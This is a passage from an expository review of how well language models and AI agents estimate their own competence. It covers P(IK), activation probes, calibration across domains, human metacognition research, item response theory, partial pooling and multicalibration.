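Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and word problems than for short answers. A model has a difficulty judging its own answers that it doesn't have with somebody else's, because it gives the answers it finds plausible and so tends to make mistakes it has trouble recognising. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models.

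### Training an estimate of what the model knows

P(IK) is meant to describe the model itself, unlike P(True), which concerns whether an answer is true, regardless of who gave it. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every training question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 20/30. This share estimates the model's competence at that question. They then added a small output to the model and trained it, together with the rest of the model, to predict the share from the question alone.

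The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions it had not seen. To show whether P(IK) also works for other kinds of task, the table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on all the tasks listed except the word problems. Each cell gives AUROC, then the Brier score.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.87 / 0.15 |
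| Arithmetic | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.11 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.12 |

On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. Its estimates were worse on passage completion, where P(IK) was low for nearly every passage and the Brier score was 0.43, well above the 0.25 that an agent would get by always answering 0.5. On unfamiliar tasks the estimates were mostly too low, so an agent that acted on them would decline work it could do. Training on more kinds of task improved discrimination on the word problems but made P(IK) too high there instead of too low.

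The Brier scores are hard to interpret precisely. Kadavath and colleagues rounded each question's success rate to 1 if it was above half and to 0 otherwise, so a model that correctly predicted a 60% chance of success scored worse than one that predicted 100%. The model also failed most of the word problems, so it could get a fairly good score on them just by giving low forecasts.

P(IK) responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article with the answer. On word problems, correct hints raised P(IK) and irrelevant ones lowered it, but misleading hints partly fooled the model. An agent that can look things up needs this kind of sensitivity because its competence depends on the documents it has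 found.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether a particular model can answer it. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.48 and 0.41. The estimates therefore contain only a little information about the particular model.

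### Linear probes

Training the whole model to estimate its own knowledge takes a lot of compute. A linear probe instead leaves the model unchanged and learns a simple rule for reading its activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers train similar classifiers on brain scans to find out what information a brain represents. In a language model, researchers can read the activation of every artificial neuron exactly.

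Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe that reads only the question. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, then let it answer and graded the result. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction w. The score for a new question with activations h is

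score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the activations lie on the side of the questions the model got right. The score is not a probability, so an agent that needs one would have to learn from further graded answers how often it succeeds at each level of the score. The probe itself is cheap. About 160 graded questions gave a robust result, 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000, and training took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. However, somebody needs access to the model's activations, which users of closed models rarely have.

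The experiment covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC across these models for probes trained only on trivia. The last column gives the AUROC of the percentages the models stated when asked how likely they were to answer correctly.

| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
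| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

How well a model appears to track its own accuracy depends on the signal used. On trivia, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.83 with the probe but only 0.58 with stated confidence. On simple arithmetic, the same model's stated confidence did better, at 0.91 against the probe's 0.84. This contradicts the paper's text, according to which the probe beat the best alternative on arithmetic by 28 to 39 points.

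Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia predicted correctness about as well on sums like 5 plus 2 as on questions about cities, and failed only on word problems that take several steps. They conclude that correctness on facts and on arithmetic may correspond to separate directions inside the model, but their results suggest that the division is between multi-step word problems and simpler questions, including simple arithmetic.

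One possible explanation is that whether a model solves such a problem depends on steps it hasn't yet carried out when the question ends. But probes trained and tested on the same kind of question did reasonably well on every dataset, so the activations apparently contain some information about success on word problems that the direction learned from trivia misses. The models also got only 11% to 44% of the word problems right, and no prompt was tailored to reasoning. The results may differ for a model that writes out its working.

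The probe may partly detect how well known the subject is. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its highest-scoring mistakes included the birth years of the painter Kazimir Malevich, which it missed by one year, and the writer A. A. Milne, which it missed by ten. When models replied "I don't know" without being explicitly invited to, the probe's scores were usually very low, which suggests that the information it detects also affects whether models answer at all.

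Other probes predict the correct answer itself. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the model's choice. The first probe was right more often than the model, so the activations seem to hold useful information that doesn't reach the output. However, that probe learned from each benchmark's answer key, which may explain some of its advantage.

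### Forecasts on programming tasks

Most of this evidence comes from short questions, but agents are more often asked to produce something. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on Python tasks, using 1,140 from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they asked a model how likely it was to write a correct solution in one attempt, and separately had it write the solution. When asking for the estimate, they warned the model that failure would be "a very costly mistake" and requested only a percentage.

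Every model was overconfident. Most discriminated better than chance, but in general the more capable models did no better than the less capable ones. The Claude models were the exception. Their overconfidence fell steadily as their general capability rose, and their AUROC appeared to improve as well. Their AUROC started low, however, and for most of them it was still below that of several Llama and GPT models.

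The fall in overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. A model that reports 90% confidence on every task is overconfident by 50 points if it passes 40% of them, and by 30 if it passes 60%. It could therefore improve on this measure just by getting better at programming. Its AUROC would stay at 0.5, so the trend in AUROC is more convincing, though it rests on only a few models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models that can reason at length before answering. Otherwise, on a short programming task, a model could write the whole solution in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in that solution. The percentage would be after-the-fact confidence, even though it would look like in-advance confidence.

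Switching reasoning off kept the measurement clean, but it also meant the experiment tested these models without one of their main abilities. The experiment therefore can't show whether a little reasoning, well short of solving the task, would improve a forecast. It might, for instance, if the model noticed that the task needs an unfamiliar library or resembles one that often goes wrong. In a separate experiment on longer tasks, models that were allowed to reason made no better forecasts than the others.

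Barkan and colleagues cite two studies, by Cash and others and by Xu and others, in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. This is surprising, since an agent has more evidence once it has produced an answer. One possible reason is that this evidence comes from the same model that made the mistake.

### Models of late 2026

Several generations of models have appeared since these experiments. In a July 2026 review of the field, Liu and colleagues report that some studies find behaviour resembling metacognition, while others conclude that language models are still far from giving effective confidence judgements.

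The newest figures mostly concern errors and abstention. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that measures both knowledge and false claims. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that 4.2% was the lowest rate of false answers among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 45% minimum matters because a model that declined every question would make no false claims.

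Such a rate also depends on the denominator. If a model gets 56 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 42, its false answers make up 2% of all the questions, 3.4% of those it attempted and 4.5% of those it didn't get right. All three rates describe the model's behaviour at one level of caution, and none of them measures whether its stated probabilities are accurate. Calculating AUROC or calibration error requires a confidence value for each question. A low rate of false answers is useful, but it doesn't show that the overconfidence Barkan and colleagues measured has gone away.

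Error rates do not always fall from one version to the next. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna in the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, that the updated version made more factual errors than the original on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, its predecessor from August. A confidence value that was accurate for the original version could therefore have been too high for the updated one.

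Research tasks raise a different problem because they may have no answer key. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for biological research. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it tended to overestimate how new small variations on existing work were. This finding was the judgement of expert graders, not a calibration score, which would require the model to state probabilities and someone to establish which of its ideas were new.

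## From single judgements to a profile of abilities

Once a task such as fixing a bug is over, an agent's confidence estimate for it is useful only if it helps with later tasks. A competence profile would let the agent expect to do well at Python and badly at organic synthesis before it sees a particular request.

Psychologists call a judgement about a single answer local confidence and a judgement about a whole task or skill global confidence. *The future of metacognition research* describes the two as levels of a hierarchy. A student who feels sure of one exam answer expects a better result in the exam, which may raise her opinion of her academic ability. Global confidence may also affect local confidence, as when a student who thinks she is bad at the subject doubts a correct answer. Global beliefs resemble Flavell's metacognitive knowledge. His theory did not specify how results change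 that knowledge, but experiments on people have begun to show how.

### How people form an overall view

Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had 29 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots. The trials came in blocks of 24, and each block mixed two "tasks" marked by different colours. A task could be easy or difficult, and participants either learned after each answer whether they were right or got no feedback. At the end of the block, participants chose the task they thought they had done better on, and their bonus depended on how well they had done on that task. They also rated their ability on both tasks.

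Participants got 85% of the easy trials and 67% of the difficult ones right, with or without feedback. They chose the easy task more often by 28 percentage points when neither task gave feedback, and by 31 points when both did. People can therefore rank their own performance without feedback. But they underrated themselves on tasks that gave none. Offered an easy task without feedback and a difficult one with it, they chose the difficult one more often, again by 28 points, although they had done much worse on it.

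In another experiment, 46 new participants rated their confidence after each answer that got no feedback. Their confidence averaged 0.80 when they were right and 0.72 when they were wrong. The difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which task they chose, and accuracy did not detectably improve the prediction once the analysis included confidence. This suggests people build a global estimate from local ones. Participants whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones picked the easier task more often, with a correlation of 0.35.

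An agent could do the same by averaging its confidence over the tasks in a domain. From the definition of overconfidence,

average confidence = success rate + overconfidence

Averaging over more tasks reduces chance variation but not overconfidence. An agent that states 90% confidence on average but passes 60% of its tasks will rate itself at 90% whether it averages over ten tasks or a thousand. It can still rank its domains correctly if it is about equally overconfident in all of them, but it can't learn its success rate this way. People have lasting biases too. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* describes underconfidence as robustly linked to symptoms of anxiety and depression, in both single judgements and long-run estimates, even when performance is intact.

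The dot experiments are a limited model for a broad agent. Every task required the same judgement about dots, and tasks varied only in difficulty and feedback, so they differed much less than chemistry and programming do. Participants might also have preferred to bet on a task they had more information about. Rouault and colleagues doubt this, because participants strongly preferred feedback when both tasks were easy but only slightly when both were difficult. Participants' ability ratings, which involved no bet, were also lower without feedback.

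Later results are mixed. *Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* found that people formed sensible global estimates without feedback or confidence ratings. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, which covered more than 3,400 people, global self-ratings barely correlated with accuracy (r = 0.03). However, the displays were easier for some participants than others, so accuracy was a poor measure of skill.

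### Is self-assessment one skill or several?

If self-assessment were a single skill, testing an agent in a few domains might show how far to trust its confidence in other domains. To test whether it is one, researchers need a score that, unlike AUROC, doesn't depend on how hard each domain is.

Suppose a listener has to say whether a recording contains a faint tone. Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

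where the hit rate is how often she reports a tone that is there, the false-alarm rate is how often she reports one that isn't, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of 2. With a fainter tone, rates of 69% and 31% give a d′ of 1. Now suppose that she bases her confidence on exactly the same evidence as her answers and wastes none of it. In the standard model, her confidence then has an AUROC of about 0.80 with the louder tone but only 0.66 with the fainter one. Her self-assessment is as good as it can be in both cases, but the fainter tone gives her less to go on.

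Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal listener would need to produce the confidence ratings we observe. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If a listener has a d′ of 2 but her confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as an ideal listener's would at a d′ of 1, her M-ratio is 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means her confidence reflects all the information behind her answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if she gets more information after answering.

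Researchers then check whether people who score high in one domain also score high in another. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018) reviewed such studies in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*. According to *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020), the review found that scores correlated between different kinds of perception, but found only equivocal evidence of a correlation between perception and memory. Many of the earlier experiments had only 23 to 52 participants, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

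Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 young adults on word pairs, general knowledge, dot displays, and a puzzle that combined adding numbers with remembering letters. Five of the six correlations in M-ratio between pairs of tasks were significant, even for pairs on which performance did not correlate. This supports the view that metacognition is a partly general skill. They had registered a plan to use AUROC but switched to the M-ratio because performance varied between tasks and people. The reason was sound, but the switch makes the test less strict.

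The size of the correlation varies in other studies. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* found 0.37 between a memory task and a learning task. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* tested over 470 people on two tasks and found a correlation of only 0.09 for the M-ratio, but 0.52 for overall confidence. On these figures, people's tendency to feel sure carries over between tasks much more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the gap may arise because M-ratios are hard to measure precisely. If only 30% of the variation in measured M-ratios reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as 0.09.

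Correlations between people also don't show whether one person judges herself equally well in different domains. In *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, the average M-ratio was 1.08 for perception and 0.73 for memory. Somebody could be better than most people at judging both her perception and her memory, and still judge her memory much less well. An agent that has to decide when to rely on its own confidence needs to know how well it judges itself in each domain compared with its other domains.

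### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated themselves. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well and to notice that they have done it badly. If this also held for artificial agents, an agent's self-assessment would be worst in its weakest domains.

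The main statistical objection to the Dunning–Kruger effect is regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Suppose everyone has equally poor self-knowledge, so that self-estimates rise by only 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation in score. The bottom quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, but these people would place themselves only 0.38 below it. They would overestimate themselves by 0.89, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by the same amount. If everyone also overrates themselves by half a standard deviation, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 1.39 and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 0.39. This pattern looks much like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though the least skilled have as much insight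 as everyone else.

The objection undermines the claim that a lack of skill causes a lack of insight. It doesn't show that people judge themselves well, since a slope of 0.3 means that they don't. Researchers can test the causal claim by measuring skill and self-assessment on separate trials, so that bad luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, and by using the M-ratio to allow for differences in performance. *Skill and self-knowledge* used separate phases and measures based on meta-d′, and its full title describes the result as an "empirical refutation" of Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

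Readers can misread a competence profile in the same way. If an evaluator tests an agent on ten tasks in each of fifty domains, the lowest-scoring domains will include some where the agent was merely unlucky. The agent's confidence in these low-scoring domains will look too high, and some of this apparent overconfidence will disappear when the evaluator runs new tasks.

### Ability minus difficulty

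A success rate also depends on which tasks the agent happened to get. Passing 60% of easy Python tasks may show less skill than passing 40% of hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is ability and b is difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. An agent with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1 and an 18% chance on one of difficulty 2.5.

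Ability can be estimated from results if the difficulties are known, usually because many other people or models have tried the same tasks. Suppose an agent attempts tasks of difficulty 0, 1 and 2 and passes the first two. The best-fitting ability makes the expected number of successes equal the actual number, 2. At θ = 1.8, the chances of passing the three tasks are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00. The predicted chance of passing a new task of difficulty 3 is then 23%. If the three tasks had each been two units harder, the same two passes would have given an ability of 3.8. Three tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate.

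A broad agent needs more than one ability. A common extension replaces θ − b with a weighted sum, such as

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

where the weights a₁ and a₂ reflect how much the task draws on each ability. Take an agent with an ability of 2 in programming and −1 in chemistry, and a chemistry simulation that draws on both with weights of 0.5 and has a difficulty of 0. The sum is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success. This version lets strong programming make up for weak chemistry. It will overestimate the agent's chances if some of the chemistry is indispensable.

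Item response theory assumes that, once the weights are set, a task's difficulty is the same for everyone. This assumption fits language models poorly when the difficulties are estimated from human results. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) describe "ability inversion", in which a model does well on advanced reasoning but is unreliable at counting or simple symbol manipulation. Such a model would pass many items that people find hard and fail some that they find easiest, so no single value of θ would describe it well.

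### Borrowing from related domains

Many domains in a broad profile will have only a few results. An agent that has passed one of four tasks in organic synthesis could take 25% as its success rate, but four tasks are little evidence. It could instead use its average over all of chemistry, say 70%, but that ignores the failures. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = (successes + k × m) / (n + k)

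where n is the number of attempts in the domain, m is the average success rate in related domains, and k is how many attempts that average counts for. With k = 12, the estimate is (1 + 8.4) / 16, or 59%. If the agent later has 25 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate falls to 30%, because its own record now outweighs the borrowed one.

The value of k should depend on how much the agent's true success rates differ between related domains. It should be large if the rates cluster closely around 70%, because the rate in a new domain is then probably similar, and small if they vary widely. In the usual version of this model, k = 12 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points between domains.

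Mazancieux and colleagues used the same principle to measure metacognition. Each participant had only 40 trials per task, so the model used the whole group's estimates to constrain each person's, pulling the most uncertain individual estimates towards the average.

Borrowing estimates from neighbouring domains misleads an agent when the similarity is only superficial. Suppose the agent's true success rate in organic synthesis is 25%. Starting from 70%, its estimate would typically stay above 50% until about the tenth attempt, by which time it would have failed seven or eight times. An agent that takes on any task when it estimates its chance of success at above 50% would make all of those attempts.

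Grouping tasks by subject can also go wrong. A "mathematics" group would combine simple sums, where the trivia-trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked, with word problems, where it failed. Grouping tasks by what they require may therefore work better.

### Profiles built from the demands of tasks

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), takes this approach. It uses 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences a task requires. A language model applies the rubrics to each question, so a question might rate 1 for reasoning and 4 for scientific knowledge.

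Zhou and colleagues collected results from 15 language models on 63 tasks. For each demand, they looked at how a model's success rate falls as the level rises, and defined its ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. Item response theory similarly sets ability equal to the difficulty at which the chance of success is 50%, but here the demand ratings come from reading the question rather than from other models' results. A new question can therefore have a demand profile before any model has attempted it.

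They then trained a predictor to estimate from the 18 ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than predictors that used the question's text instead of the ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. A broad agent needs this kind of prediction, but the prediction depends on the rating model detecting what makes a question hard. For example, the wording of a request may give no sign that it depends on an undocumented quirk in a piece of software.

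The evaluators, not the model, built this profile by writing the rubrics, grading the answers and training the predictor. A model can have an accurate profile of this kind without being able to use it. An agent could consult such a profile or rate its own tasks, but that would not show that it predicts its results better than an outside observer would.

Burnell and colleagues propose another profile that evaluators would build by testing a system on ten broad faculties, including memory, reasoning and metacognition. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of a representative sample of educated adults that the system outperforms. This is useful for comparing systems with people, but it doesn't directly give a system's chance of success on a task. A system at the 80th percentile in reasoning might pass nearly all of one set of reasoning tasks and almost none of a harder set. Burnell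 and colleagues suggest item response theory as one way to calculate the scores, and want each score to include an uncertainty estimate.

Some parts of any such profile will have much less evidence behind them than others. Fang and colleagues divide the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 narrower skills, and used this scheme to sort 15,934 papers from 2023 to 2025. Language comprehension and reasoning were each a main subject of more than a fifth of the papers, but six domains appeared in fewer than 2%. The scheme also arranges the domains in layers, with memory supporting language and language supporting more complex abilities. These links could help decide which domains should share evidence, but Fang and colleagues took them from research on people and have not validated them.

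### Language models across domains

Reviews contain little evidence on whether self-assessment in language models is general across domains. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* finds that people and models sometimes seem quite aligned in their metacognition but that many differences remain. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues knew of no work on whether a single mechanism in a model handles self-assessment in every domain. They cite one paper as early evidence that the quality of self-assessment differs between domains, but that paper has since changed a great deal.

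The current version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Cacioli measured how much this signal reduced uncertainty about whether an answer was right, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table gives the results by subject for 5,000 trivia questions, leaving out those that fitted none of the subjects.

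| Subject | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

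Every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology, although for two models it was only slightly more informative on the next-lowest subject. Gemma's confidence was more than three times as informative on pop culture as on science and technology, so averaging this measure over all subjects would give a poor estimate for either one.

An early version of the paper reported M-ratios, and Liu and colleagues relied on these. Cacioli later dropped them because calculating d′ requires a choice between two options, which open-ended questions don't have, and forcing the calculation puts the ratio near 1 for every model. He also found that his automatic marking had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the model had put them in a longer sentence. Correcting this changed which models had the most informative confidence. The corrected marking still rejects some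 right answers, so small differences in the table may not be real. Unlike the M-ratio, the replacement measure doesn't adjust for the strength of the evidence behind each answer. Science questions may have given the models less to go on, like the fainter tone.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked three models from 2025 whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, on 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task. Because every question had two options, Servajean and Servajean could calculate M-ratios. These ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much but not all of the available information.

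For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but the M-ratio did not. AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′ across models and tasks, which suggests that AUROC mostly reflected how easy the task was. The M-ratio of the third model, Mistral-Medium-2508, did differ between tasks, and was 0.13 and 0.20 higher on the first task than on the other two. All three tasks involved classifying a single sentence, so they covered a much narrower range of abilities than domains such as programming and chemistry would.

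Psychologists test whether people who judge themselves accurately in one domain also do so in another. Neither study had enough models to repeat this test. Mazancieux and colleagues estimated such correlations from 181 participants, while these studies had four and three models.

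## Why breadth makes self-knowledge harder

An agent that works in many domains can misjudge its competence for several reasons that hardly affect a system with one job. These reasons are worth separating because a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, grading more of the agent's work helps when there is little evidence of its performance, but not when nobody can tell whether the work succeeded.

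### Averages hide errors

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on every task. It passes 95% of the tasks in half of its domains and 65% in the other half. If tasks come equally often from each half, its overall success rate is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet its confidence is off by 15 percentage points in every domain. If its user wants it to attempt only tasks with at least a 75% chance of success, it will attempt all of them, including those where its chance is 65%.

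The Brier score reflects the loss but doesn't show where it comes from. This agent's score averages 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If it had stated 95% confidence in its stronger domains and 65% in its weaker ones, its score would have averaged 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the hidden 0.15 gap between confidence and accuracy in each domain.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues make this argument about language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). In their example, a model answers questions about US state capitals and supplies academic citations for theorems in functional analysis. It could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated on the two together. A system with one job can have the same problem, as the bird classifier did with rare birds, but a broad agent has many more domains whose errors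 can cancel.

Language models add to the problem by using very few different confidence scores. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai in which models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and over 75% of the scores fell on three values. A model that answers "90%" to most requests will give the same score to tasks with very different success rates.

An evaluator can look for hidden errors by splitting the results by domain. *I-CALM* (2026) did this for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Calibration was similar in most subjects but notably worse in law and engineering. This approach only works if the evaluator picks the right domains. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) presents a method that instead learns from the tasks themselves where confidence is too high or too low. Tests on twelve language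 models and four benchmarks found real differences, which varied with the dataset, model family and model size. Overall calibration is therefore a better guide for some models than for others, and an evaluator has to test each model to find out which.

### Evidence runs thin

Checking every domain separately takes a lot of results. To estimate a success rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

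n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

trials. For a success rate near 50% and a margin of 5 points, this comes to 385. It falls to 139 for a success rate near 90%. A thousand domains with success rates near 50% would take 385,000 trials, and about 50 of the thousand estimates would still be off by more than 5 points, because each one has a 5% chance of missing.

Many requests also combine domains, and an agent's success rate on a combination may not follow from its rates on the parts. A thousand domains form 499,500 pairs, so testing each pair about 385 times would take about 192 million trials. Those trials would give only an overall success rate for each pair. Checking the agent's calibration, such as whether it succeeds 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, requires enough trials at each confidence level.

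Real requests aren't spread evenly across domains either. Suppose the most common of the thousand domains gets twice as many requests as the second, three times as many as the third, and so on down to the last. The most common domain then gets 13% of all requests, and the rarest gets about one in 7,500. The agent would need roughly 2.9 million requests to get 385 results in the rarest domain.

Published experiments are far smaller than this. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept 99 short questions per model, which is enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. If those questions were spread evenly over ten subjects, the margin of error in each subject would be about 30 points.

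Partial pooling uses results from related domains to reduce the number of trials needed. But somebody has to decide which domains are related, and there is no single correct answer.

### One task, several groups

Suppose an agent passes 90% of its Python tasks and 30% of its organic chemistry tasks. A user asks it for a Python program that predicts the products of a reaction. The task belongs to both groups, so the agent's record supports forecasting either a 90% or a 30% chance of success.

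Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever we can classify a case in several ways and its probability depends on which we choose. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects most theories of probability, including many that don't define probability as a frequency.

The narrowest of these groups, Python programs for organic chemistry, is useful only if it contains enough examples. If the agent has written 200 such programs, their success rate is a better guide than the rate for either broader group, but it may have written only three. The group can also always be narrowed further, for example to programs that predict reaction products with a particular library. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe the same difficulty in life insurance. An insurer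 estimating how likely Alice is to die within a year can't use only people identical to her, because there aren't any. The insurer has to include people who differ from Alice in some ways, and different choices of whom to include give different mortality rates.

Unlike Alice, who can live through the coming year only once, an artificial agent can be tested by running it on the same task many times and counting its successes. But this takes so much effort that it defeats the purpose of a forecast.

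Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is less serious for anyone who makes many forecasts. Suppose two forecasting models, A and B, both match the agent's success rate in every group anyone has checked, but often disagree by more than 5 points about individual tasks. We can split the tasks where they disagree this much into those where A's forecast is higher and those where B's is. On the larger set, the models' average forecasts differ by more than 5 points, so at least one model must be off by 2.5 points or more, and the results show how to correct it. Each correction lowers that model's Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end with two models that rarely disagree much.

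They estimate that about 34,000 graded cases would be enough to make two models with Brier scores of 0.1 or less agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases. That is a modest number for a widely used agent, but the remaining 5% may not be a random selection. If the agent works in a thousand equally common domains, the models could still disagree about every task in 50 of them. The models could also agree and both be wrong.

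### Calibration on every group

Since no single grouping is right, a forecaster can try to be calibrated on many groupings at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) called this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with discrimination, such as a bank assigning everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That estimate could be correct on average and still be unfair to the members who would certainly repay. An agent that states 30% on every chemistry task makes the same kind of mistake.

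Multicalibration starts from a collection of groups and a tolerance α. It requires that

|P(success | task in G, stated confidence = v) − v| ≤ α

for every group G in the collection and every value v that the forecaster uses. The full definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group. Groups can overlap, so the program that predicts reaction products may count as Python, as chemistry and as a task that needs a library. The collection can't include every conceivable group, because one of these would consist of exactly the tasks the agent happened to fail. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict it to groups that a simple computation can pick out from what is known about each case beforehand, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes.

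The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any forecasts, such as the agent's own stated confidence, and round them to a fixed set of values.
2. For each group and each value, compare the value with the success rate of the tasks in that group that received it.
3. If every gap is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise choose a group and value with a large gap, and move those forecasts up or down to match the success rate.
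5. Round the forecasts again and return to step 2.

Correcting the Python forecasts also changes some chemistry forecasts, so the algorithm may have to correct the same group more than once. It still stops, because each correction lowers the Brier score by about the square of the gap times the share of tasks affected. For the agent that always states 80%, raising the forecasts in its stronger domains to 95% lowers the score from 0.16 to about 0.149, and lowering the others to 65% brings it to 0.1375. Becoming multicalibrated therefore reduces accuracy very little, if at all, and often improves it.

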